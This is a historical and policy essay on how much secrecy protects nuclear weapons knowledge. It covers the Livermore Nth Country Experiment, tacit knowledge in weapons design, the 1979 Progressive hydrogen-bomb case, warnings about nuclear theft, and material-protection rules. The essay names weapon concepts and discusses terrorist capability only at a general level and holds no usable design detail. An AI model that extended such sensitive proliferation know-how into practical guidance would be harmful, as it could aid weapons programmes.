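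Someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not, because Livermore was selective in hiring physicists and even more so with postdoctoral researchers. He put the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. That qualifies the result, but the top quarter included many people, and a government that can staff a reactor and a reprocessing plant can probably find three physicists as good.

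### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

The rule that any material could take any shape removed one of the most laborious parts of the job. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that making a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that documents do not convey. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a textbook. MacKenzie reprinted the article with light changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

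The physicists who first planned Los Alamos expected an easy job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that the theoretical problems would need "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plans for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from surprises in the physics, but much of it came from problems the planners had considered routine workshop tasks, such as casting metal and explosives to an unusual standard. The three physicists at Livermore also kept underestimating their task, even though it did not include casting metal or explosives.

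MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs left out important physics, and that they needed judgment to know when to believe the results. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had around fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One man had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and given up. The factories also depended on judgment, and sent Livermore 150 to 200 queries a month about each weapon system, asking whether a particular nick or scratch mattered.

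Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but found that designers who favoured a ban also thought judgment mattered. They give more weight to the objection that their witnesses had worked on compact, highly refined weapons. A bigger, cruder bomb leaves more room for error, and the Nth country would have been content with one.

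Countries that tried to copy a bomb provide evidence that does not depend on the designers' own accounts. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet team took slightly longer than the original project, and Khariton later said that the information did not greatly reduce the number of experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work, but still needed five years. In 1944 the planners of Britain's atomic research establishment expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons combined. By 1952 the programme had more than 1,000 non-industrial staff on weapons alone. Pakistan reportedly received a detailed, proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

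In nearly all these cases the country was also building its plutonium or enrichment plants, so the years it took are weak evidence of how long design alone takes. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot separate the two. One exception is Livermore, which opened in 1952 and had all the fissile material it needed and access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs, in 1953, fizzled, and the first left its tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

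Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, though, and its failures may have come more from ambitious designs than from missing skill. Foreign programmes, which mostly started with something simpler, seem to have succeeded at their first tests, at least up to 1995. This is evidence against the idea that only people trained by Manhattan Project veterans can build a bomb. Each new programme seems to have needed time and staff to develop tacit knowledge, but this did not stop any that had the material and kept going. Some of the skill is also available elsewhere, and MacKenzie and Spinardi mention civil nuclear power and conventional munitions. They also considered tacit knowledge a major obstacle to putting human expertise into artificially intelligent machines, but they were writing long before today's AI systems.

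The article is best known for its argument that if every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, the people with the skill would die, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it even with the surviving documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

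### Documents as a barrier

Locking up documents controls only the part of bomb-making knowledge that is easiest to do without, because people carry the skill that nobody can write down. The Soviet Union had the documents and still needed four years and an industry to build a bomb, while the three physicists in the Livermore experiment worked without them and produced a design that the laboratory called a success. Frank said in his briefings that many people after the war had believed in an atomic secret that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper", but most technical people thought that understanding was much harder to transfer.

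Secret documents can still help a weapons programme. A tested design comes with assurance that it works, which three physicists in a library cannot supply for their own. That assurance was part of why Khariton's team chose to copy. Such a document saves a programme some false starts and worry, so it is worth protecting even though secrecy was never the main barrier. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly describe tacit knowledge as friction that slows programmes down, and call control over fissile material the key component of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides the will, including fissile material, chemists, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A government could get few of these by stealing a file.

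### A secret design from public sources

The Livermore design was Restricted Data from the moment the physicists wrote it down, so Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden needed security clearances to work with their own ideas. They were warned at the start, in the experiment's rules, that anything they deduced from unclassified books would need protection. They filled 35 classified notebooks. The briefing was classified Secret, though someone joked that it should be "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

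The Department of Energy released part of the 1967 report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). It continues to withhold the bibliography, although anyone could have read the listed publications in the 1960s. One argument for withholding it is that the list would save a reader the work the physicists did to find the useful publications among many useless ones and decide which to trust. The National Security Archive, which works to get documents released, finds it hard to fault the view that design information deserves special protection.

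It has nevertheless appealed against the cuts to the 1969 report, because it suspects that the censors removed information the department had already made public. That information may include the physicists' reasons for choosing plutonium, which anyone can read in the 1967 report.

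## The Progressive magazine and the hydrogen bomb, 1979

The three physicists at Livermore worked for a weapons laboratory and had accepted its rules, so nobody disputed the government's right to lock up their notebooks. In 1979 the Department of Energy claimed the same power over Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance. He had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and needs a fission bomb to set it off. In March, a judge barred the magazine from printing the article. The government dropped the case in September, the day after a newspaper printed another amateur's account of the weapon, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

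### Six months of open research

Morland was a former Air Force pilot with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. His main example in the magazine (Knoll, Morland and colleagues, 1979) was a letter that Representative Ronald Dellums sent to the Department of Energy in October 1978, asking why it expected a plutonium shortage. The department classified his questions, saying they contained secret data. Morland thought that if an amateur could work out the most famous secret of all, people would stop deferring to experts who declared such subjects off limits.

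He spent six months reading books, recruitment brochures and environmental impact statements, touring weapons plants and interviewing scores of scientists and engineers. A student in Alabama gave him a clue from workers at a weapon-components factory, and people who knew the weapons programme confirmed that his conclusions were correct. His research was therefore a less strict test of public knowledge than the Livermore experiment, in which the bomb designers could not ask an expert whether they were right.

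The magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers, including four physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, recall finding serious technical errors and none of the numbers a designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. Most of them expected publication to do no harm, but one, George Stanford, worried that it would make the hydrogen bomb seem somewhat less mysterious and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

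Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print the article and then gave it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department their final version for fact-checking. Officials told them that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the editors refused. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said Warren had not read the manuscript.

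### The injunction of 26 March

Both sides returned to court in Milwaukee on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) had already decided that the government was entitled to an injunction, but he gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept mediation instead. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement, and Warren proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. *The Progressive* declined, and Knoll wrote that the country's founders had not put a mediation process into the Bill of Rights.

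Warren issued the injunction on 26 March. His order of 15 June gives that date, as do DeVolpi and colleagues. The restraining order was also due to expire at five o'clock that day, and without an injunction the magazine would then have been free to publish. The published opinion is dated 28 March because Warren signed his formal findings then, and they describe the injunction as entered "this day".

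### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government relied on the "born secret" reading of Restricted Data. In a brief quoted in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), its lawyers argued that even if parts of the article were Morland's "original work product", they were still secret. Much of the article came from published sources, but the lawyers argued that public facts can become secret when somebody draws them together. On this theory, officials can classify a writer's selection, combination and explanation of public facts, even if they have no power over any of the facts individually, if publishing it would do the country immediate and irreparable harm.

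Goodale, an executive at the company that owned The New York Times, objected that every invention combines facts in the public domain, so the government's theory would let it control any new idea about atomic weapons.

The theory has some merit, because selecting facts takes skill. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Few of the millions of people who could see the photograph could have done the calculation. The same reasoning supports withholding the Livermore experiment's reading list. But a good compilation is most useful to a reader with little time or training, and a government with a weapons programme can pay people to do the selecting.

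The government's most prominent witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos. He stated in an affidavit that sizeable parts of the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. He had not found these ideas in the public literature and did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. Physicists for the defence pointed to an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. One of the affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* included an estimate that the ideas would take hours to reach, "not years".

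Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore who testified for the defence, thought Bethe had signed without seeing all the evidence, and wrote to him that April. Their ten letters, some classified until 2001, appear in Bethe and Kidder (2002), *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder pointed out that a Soviet physicist had openly described one of the disputed concepts in 1976, in work on fusion energy. A science magazine had then reported that officials in Washington were telephoning American laboratories to keep the talk quiet. German researchers had told Kidder that they knew the idea and knew it was classified.

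Bethe replied that a foreigner would have to be "very astute" to connect these publications, and that the most creative scientists do not read much. Kidder answered that a government seriously interested in hydrogen bombs would set up a study group to search the literature. Any country that could use the secret could already build a fission bomb, so it would have the physicists to do this. Kidder argued that if the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, other governments would search for it systematically. His argument was stronger than Bethe's, because the article could do the harm Warren feared only by helping a government, and a government was the reader least likely to need it.

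Bethe's best evidence was France, which had competent scientists and a strong desire for a hydrogen bomb but took about eight years to get from its first fission test in 1960 to its first thermonuclear test. (Bethe wrote that it took ten years, because he dated the first test to 1958.) Kidder suggested that other technical or political problems might have caused the delay, and noted that France did not have the Soviet disclosure of 1976. Neither man could show how much of the delay came from missing the idea. The French case does suggest that a capable country can lose years because it lacks the idea, and Bethe never gave up that view.

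In a short note at the end of the correspondence, Bethe did concede that Kidder was right about the encyclopedia and the science magazine. Kidder took this to mean that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe may have conceded less than that. In his last letter, Kidder had argued only that the encyclopedia's diagrams were secret under the government's own classification guide, and that the magazine cited the Soviet paper. Bethe accepted both points but did not say he was withdrawing his affidavit. Nobody submitted the letters to the court.

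Kidder and Bethe disagreed less about how much secrecy could achieve. Kidder considered the supply of fissile material "the only real limitation" on the spread of nuclear weapons. He also argued that a hydrogen bomb would require several nuclear tests, at least one of them large, which could bring sanctions or even a military attack. Bethe found these arguments "well taken", but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defense for as long as possible.

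### Judge Warren's "disparity of risk"

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. He worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid mistaken approaches. He cited the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic step of the chain reaction out of their equation, a mistake no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test. This was weaker evidence, because most other countries had no fission bomb either, and many had never tried to build one.

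American courts strongly presume that prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a court could stop publication only if disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren thought Morland's article met this test. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were history, while the article contained technical information on a weapon, and that, unlike in 1971, Congress had passed a law that specifically covered the material.

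He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk" and blocked publication because of it.

This argument compares the worst possible result of publishing with the certain result of censorship, without accounting for how likely the worst result is. For the article to cause a thermonuclear war, a government that had fission bombs, or was close to having them, would have to read it, trust it and save time by using it. That government would then have to end up in a war that would not have happened, or would have been much less destructive, without its hydrogen bomb. Warren's findings do not address these steps. He found that publication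 "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb and, four findings later, that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". He cited no evidence to justify the change from "could" to "will".

A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain. But a judge who never estimates the chance could use the same argument to suppress a physics textbook, which might also help a weapons programme a little. Warren compared the article to wartime reports of troop movements, which courts may stop from being published. An enemy can act on such a report within days, whereas a country starting from Morland's article would need years.

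The argument better supports a short delay. A judge who is still learning the facts can hold an article back and release it later, but he cannot recall it once it is published. The New York Times took roughly this view on 11 March, when it called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price". Two weeks later its editors had concluded the government had failed to prove its case. Warren also considered only the danger of publishing, although the lawsuit itself could reveal secrets.

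### How the lawsuit spread the secret

To win the injunction, the government had to swear in public affidavits that Morland was essentially right. The Argonne physicists had read a draft but could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. They learned this from the affidavits, as did any foreign government that had seen a copy and followed the case. The affidavits confirmed general ideas rather than a particular device, so they gave much less assurance than a tested design like the one Soviet scientists copied. Kidder thought the article would actually mislead a designer. Still, the government had publicly confirmed what it had declined to confirm since the 1950s.

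The Argonne physicists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. His committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied the government and printed the letter. In all, seven newspapers published it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

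In May 1979 a more serious failure came to light at Los Alamos. Two secret weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the laboratory's library. The government later agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the mistake to a programme that had declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) reported that the department had taken shortcuts and used some reviewers who did not understand the reports. One very sensitive document had been available since July 1975, and nobody had recorded who read or copied it. GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reported that about 6% of one group of rechecked documents had been wrongly declassified.

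The reports had been put on the shelves by mistake before the lawsuit, and the lawsuit made the mistake worse. The government argued in court that only these two documents contained authoritative information and that everything else in print was a "literature of speculation". Anyone who had copied the reports in the previous four years could learn from the published ruling that they were genuine.

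Reporters and hobbyists also began retracing Morland's search. The Milwaukee Sentinel ran articles on 30 April and 1 May that touched on the disputed concepts. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, held a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. When a copy of Morland's article surfaced in Australia, two American officials flew there to investigate.

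The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. He refused on 15 June. By November, the government had still not let Knoll read the opinion. In the version now in the law reports, Warren names the three concepts as "separate stages, compression and radiation coupling". He accepted that information on the first two was available, but considered the newspaper and magazine articles too vague to reveal the third. He ruled that the government's mistake had not legally put the Los Alamos reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained them.

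That last point should have counted for more, because a foreign agent who had copied a report would still have it, whatever its legal status. In March the government had the "heavy burden" of justifying the injunction. But in June Warren kept it in force partly because the defence had not shown that the injunction had become useless. Showing this would have required library records that did not exist.

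Kidder thought the government should have let the article appear without comment. Bethe asked whether officials should then let anyone publish a major military secret, for fear of drawing attention to it. His objection is strong when a secret exists in a few documents and one person is about to release them, because stopping that person may protect it. It is weaker when other people can work out the secret themselves, because an injunction against one magazine does not stop them and the publicity gives them a reason to try.

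### The Hansen letter and the government's retreat

Hansen, who had not seen Morland's article, put together his own description of a hydrogen bomb and sent it to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed more. The Department of Energy classified the letter. On 15 September the government obtained a restraining order to keep the Daily Californian from printing it. The next day the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home town, printed it in full. (Some accounts call the Press Connection a student newspaper, probably confusing it with the Daily Californian.)

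On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases, citing the *Press Connection*'s publication of the letter. Three appeal judges had heard *The Progressive*'s case four days earlier. By then the government was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. *Restricted Data* (2015) describes the withdrawal as an apparent attempt to avoid an unfavourable ruling, and DeVolpi and colleagues also thought the letter gave the government a way to retreat. This explanation is plausible, though nobody knows how the judges would have ruled.

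The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* printed the article unchanged in its November issue. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 so far (*Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into the leaks and closed it a year later without prosecuting anyone.

### Thermonuclear states then and now

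In 1979 the five countries with hydrogen bombs were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. According to the historian Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, no other country developed one during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998, and North Korea claimed one in 2017. Today's total is therefore between five and eight, depending on how many of these cases one accepts.

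These numbers do not show whether publication did harm. Warren feared that the article would save a country time, and today's total would be the same whether a country built its hydrogen bomb in 1998 or 2003. India and North Korea had their own reasons for wanting the weapon and their own physicists. If either got help from published sources, that help could have come from Hansen's letter, the Soviet paper or the American fusion research that the government declassified in the 1990s. The small number of new thermonuclear states also does not prove that the article was harmless, because most countries never wanted a hydrogen bomb.

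Bethe's letters allow a slightly better test because they name the countries that worried him: South Africa and Argentina most, and India and Brazil somewhat less. South Africa built a few fission bombs and later dismantled them, while Argentina and Brazil never built any. Only India later claimed to have a hydrogen bomb, nineteen years after the article appeared. So in at least three of the four countries, the article did not lead to the weapon he feared. India might have taken longer without it, but its programme already had fission bombs and nearly two decades to work, so it probably did not depend on the article.

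Wellerstein concludes that information was not the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb, since any country that wanted to use Morland's article would first need fission bombs and a large nuclear industry. Morland's hopes for the article, like the government's fears, mostly went unrealized. When he explained the secret at a press conference, the reporters were politely bored. A former official of the US arms control agency later judged that the article had increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control.

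### What the courts never decided

*The Progressive* wanted a ruling on the law even after the government dropped the case. Its lawyers warned that officials could again silence a publisher for months and then drop the case before an appeals court could decide it. The injunction ended without such a decision. Later judges may cite Warren's published opinion, but it does not bind other courts.

It therefore remains unsettled whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment she has them, and whether a compilation of public facts can be Restricted Data. It is also unclear whether the Atomic Energy Act covers publication. The Act makes it a crime to "communicate" Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren read "communicate" to include publishing in a magazine. Goodale pointed out that a judge in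 the Pentagon Papers case had refused to read similar wording in the Espionage Act that way, but he conceded that the Atomic Energy Act, unlike the Espionage Act, expressly provides for injunctions.

The government had less power to classify other kinds of information. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes an order by President Carter that covered national security information in general. Under that order, officials could not classify private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired ownership of the research. The order did not change the Atomic Energy Act.

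The Department of Energy was more cautious in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb. It asked him for extensive changes but did not try to stop publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). The New York Times reported the dispute, and the book topped Amazon's lists for physics, nuclear physics and military technology.

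## How the theft warnings of the 1970s shaped the protection of nuclear material

By the time Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article, the American officials who oversaw plutonium and HEU already assumed that a thief might not need secret designs to build a bomb. In November 1973 the GAO reported that people with the right expertise and resources could make a crude weapon from stolen material. About 600 organisations had permission to hold special nuclear material, but only 95 had to meet the Atomic Energy Commission's protection rules. The commission had exempted the rest because they held small amounts or material it did not consider strategically important.

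### Theodore Taylor and *Nuclear Theft*

Theodore Taylor did more than anyone else to make this assumption widely known. He stated in *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor*, sworn in 1983, that he designed nuclear explosives at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1956, and later helped design a research reactor and advised the government on safeguards. In 1974 he and Mason Willrich, a law professor, published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards*, a study for the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project.

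Willrich and Taylor argued that the information needed for a crude fission bomb was already public. A few people, and conceivably one person working alone, could build one if they got hold of the material. The nuclear industry planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel and use it in fresh fuel, which would put tonnes of plutonium into factories and onto trucks. Willrich and Taylor thought governments could keep the risk of theft low, but only by protecting the material itself.

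Taylor's forecasts were gloomier. He thought at one point that it was already too late to prevent somebody from making a few bombs, and at another that it would be too late in ten or fifteen years. No group is known to have made a bomb in the half century since. Outsiders also could not check much of his technical judgment, because he could not publish what he knew from Los Alamos.

The book was one of several critical studies in 1973 and 1974. In *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment*, Tamplin and Cochran (1976) told Congress that these studies had led the Atomic Energy Commission to tighten its rules in 1974. Both men worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed plutonium fuel. They pointed out that one of the studies, which David Rosenbaum and others wrote for the commission, had found even the new rules inadequate.

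Much of the argument was about how many attackers a site should be able to resist. Rosenbaum's team proposed planning for fifteen highly trained people, three of them employees of the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating civil nuclear companies in 1975, consulted the FBI and other agencies and estimated that an attack would likely involve six to eight outsiders, or two or three employees acting together. The rules required two armed guards. NRC staff told Tamplin and Cochran that two guards could hold off as many as ten attackers until help came, if the attackers had only small arms. Cochran replied that Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who had joined her kidnappers in a bank robbery, had been much better armed than that.

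In 1976 the NRC reviewed fifteen sites against a much smaller threat of one dishonest employee or three armed intruders with inside help. According to *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter in a 1977 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the NRC judged eight of them adequate. That February, a reporter had revealed that workers handling bomb-grade uranium at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, went home without being searched, under an "honor system".

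Tamplin and Cochran did not think better guards would solve the problem. They argued that protecting a large plutonium industry would turn power companies into "armed camps" and require security clearances, psychological tests and police files on possible terrorists. They also complained that people who promised to keep the risk acceptably low never said how many thefts per decade they would accept. Willrich and Taylor were more hopeful, but both pairs agreed that keeping weapon designs secret offered little protection.

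### The student designs

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton junior, spent several months designing a bomb for a class on arms control, using library books and unclassified government documents. He needed a good mark, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, and he wanted to show how easily terrorists could do the same. IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated A Student's Paper For Designing A Nuclear Bomb* reports that the nuclear scientist Frank Chilton thought the design was almost certain to work. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who taught the class with Harold Feiveson, later wrote that he was frightened mainly by how quickly a student could gather the information. Phillips got an A, and the government classified the paper although all its sources were public, according to Time.

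Two years later Dimitri Rotow, a Harvard economics student, told a Senate subcommittee about a longer collection of designs that he had drawn up from public sources. Taylor reviewed it and took it seriously. (Rotow was also the researcher who found the secret reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos in 1979.)

These papers made headlines, but they were weak evidence that a beginner could build a working bomb. Chilton gave an opinion on a drawing, and nobody ran experiments for Phillips or corrected his numbers, as the Livermore staff had for the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment. Even the physicists' design, which was much more careful, left its reviewers unsure how large the explosion would be. Phillips and Rotow also had no nuclear material and no workshop in which to shape it. They did show that a determined beginner could produce a plausible sketch from public sources, so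 a protection system could not safely assume that thieves would be unable to do the same.

### India's test in 1974

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT and called the test a peaceful explosion. Its scientists had not needed a stolen design. Exporting countries concluded that civil equipment could supply the hard part of a weapons programme, and several of them soon began the talks that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

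The 1974 test also led the United States to restrict the reactor fuel it exported. For years it had exported research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium. After the test, it returned to an older rule that kept fuel for new exports below 20% uranium-235, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

The thieves Taylor warned about and India's government posed different problems, but plutonium fuel would have made both worse. According to an expert study excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, ordinary power reactors gave terrorists nothing to steal that they could use directly in a bomb, because fresh fuel was too dilute and the plutonium was still mixed into the spent fuel. The threat would emerge only if companies separated the plutonium or introduced reactors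 that needed HEU. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. Britain and France continued reprocessing, and Japan later built up a large plutonium stock too.

### Could a group with stolen material build a bomb?

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1977 that "some clever and competent" groups could possibly design and build a crude device. In the 1980s Taylor returned to the question with Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and three other weapons specialists. Their paper, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, concluded that a group with no weapons experience could build a crude device if it had the material, enough time and money, and a team with several specialities. This was more cautious than the 1974 book, which allowed for one person working alone.

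Both sides of the later debate have used the paper. The University of Vermont's *NEG/TERRORISM/NUCLEAR*, a file of quotations for student debaters, cites it under a heading stating that nuclear devices are beyond terrorists. But the quoted passage is about sophisticated devices, which Mark, Taylor and colleagues thought a "fly-by-night terrorist group" could not produce. They could imagine a group producing even these with state support.

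The best-known sceptic is the political scientist John Mueller. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, Mueller (2008) argues that a group would have to overcome many independent barriers, including buying or stealing HEU, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret for a long time, and that governments are very unlikely to hand over a weapon. If there were twenty such barriers and a group had an even chance at each, it would succeed about one time in a million. According to Stigler's (2011) review of his later book, *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller also thinks that building a bomb would require experiments no such group could carry out.

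Mueller's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the barriers are independent. A group with the money and discipline to obtain HEU is more likely than most to find a good metallurgist, and it may be able to try again after a failure. The barriers are real, but multiplying the probabilities of overcoming them as if they were unrelated makes the result look far more exact than it is.

Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, reach the opposite conclusion about capability. They judge that a well-organised and sophisticated group could potentially carry out a nuclear attack, though it would be among the hardest things the group could attempt. They see "few grounds for confidence" that such a group would fail if it had enough material. A Belfer Center reply to the sceptics quotes Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, as saying that the thought of a terrorist with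 a nuclear weapon kept every senior leader awake at night. Leaders' fear is weak evidence of how likely terrorists were to get one.

There was also reason to doubt that terrorists wanted a nuclear weapon. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no group that had tried to get plutonium or HEU for a weapon, and no terrorist attack in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people. Many experts thought mass murder would lose terrorists their supporters. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, showed that some groups did not reason this way. Commentary still judged afterwards that the risk of a terrorist bomb was much lower than most people thought, though not zero.

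Much of the disagreement arises because Bunn and Wier and Mueller address different questions. Bunn and Wier ask what a capable group could do with the material, while Mueller, whose estimate is very low, also counts the difficulty of getting it. Guards and vaults create part of that difficulty, so a low overall risk is no reason to remove them. For policy, the safest guide to the first question seems to be the weapons specialists' judgment that building a bomb would be hard and uncertain, but possible.

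### What each rule controls

The international rules grew up piecemeal, and no single one covers all the material or every threat.

| Measure | What it controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | Diversion of material by the state that holds it | IAEA inspectors |
| IAEA protection guidance, first issued in the 1970s | Theft and sabotage, through recommended standards | Each state, for itself |
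| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, 1980 | Civil material in international transport; members must also make theft a crime | Each member, for itself |
| Amendment of 2005, in force since 2016 | Civil material in use, storage and transport at home, and sabotage of plants | Each member, for itself |
| Removal of HEU from civilian sites | Whether there is anything to steal | The countries that send and receive it |

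Only safeguards give international inspectors a duty to verify. Governments were unwilling to let outsiders test their guards and alarms, partly because a report on a site's defences would help a thief. The IAEA sends teams to advise on protection only when a country asks. Members of the original convention had no binding duty to protect civil material that stayed within their borders until 36 years later.

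The required protection depends on the type and quantity of material, which is divided into three categories. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, the operator must also vet everyone who enters, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force.

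A store holding 6 kg of uranium-235 is in Category I if the uranium is HEU. If the same 6 kg is in fuel enriched to 19.75%, the store is in Category III, because a thief would supposedly have to enrich the fuel further. With ten times as much of this fuel, the store is in Category II, and it stays there however much more the operator adds. Highly radioactive spent fuel can drop a category because the radiation makes it dangerous to carry off.

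### Taking HEU away

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these reactors were at universities and institutes that could not have afforded the kind of guards a weapons plant has. Taylor made his 1983 declaration in a dispute over the reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and argued that a university should not hold such fuel at all.

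After the 2001 attacks, the United States and Russia worked together to convert these reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75% and to take back the HEU. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) describes one such operation, in which a Russian cargo plane carrying two nearly indestructible steel canisters landed in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, on 19 September 2004. Guards with machine guns watched as officials unloaded the canisters and drove them to a research reactor, where a team of Americans, Russians and international officials was waiting.

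Once the material is gone, nobody there has to guard it, so its security no longer depends on the competence of the local government. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates that countries without nuclear weapons now hold about 4 tonnes of HEU, about a third of one per cent of the world's stock. But not every country is moving away from HEU. An industry source told IPFM in 2026 that China's second new fast reactor is also running on Russian HEU.

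### Tonnes in stock, kilograms to account for

According to the panel's latest figures, the world had 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, or about 71,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The 1,240 tonnes of HEU would add 44,000 if all of it were enriched to 90%. A protection system can therefore keep 99.99% of the material safe and still lose enough for several weapons.

Most of the HEU, about 1,100 tonnes, is in weapons or available for them, and so are about 140 tonnes of the plutonium. IAEA inspections and the convention's rules do not cover these military stocks. Outsiders estimate them largely from what is known of past production, and the estimates can easily be off by tonnes, so published figures would not reveal a missing kilogram. The owners may keep much better records, but nobody else can check them. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states are becoming less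 open about their arsenals, and the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces expired in February 2026.

Some of the material that states had set aside from weapons may be used in weapons again. France has said it will use plutonium and HEU from warheads it dismantled in the 1990s to make new warheads as necessary.

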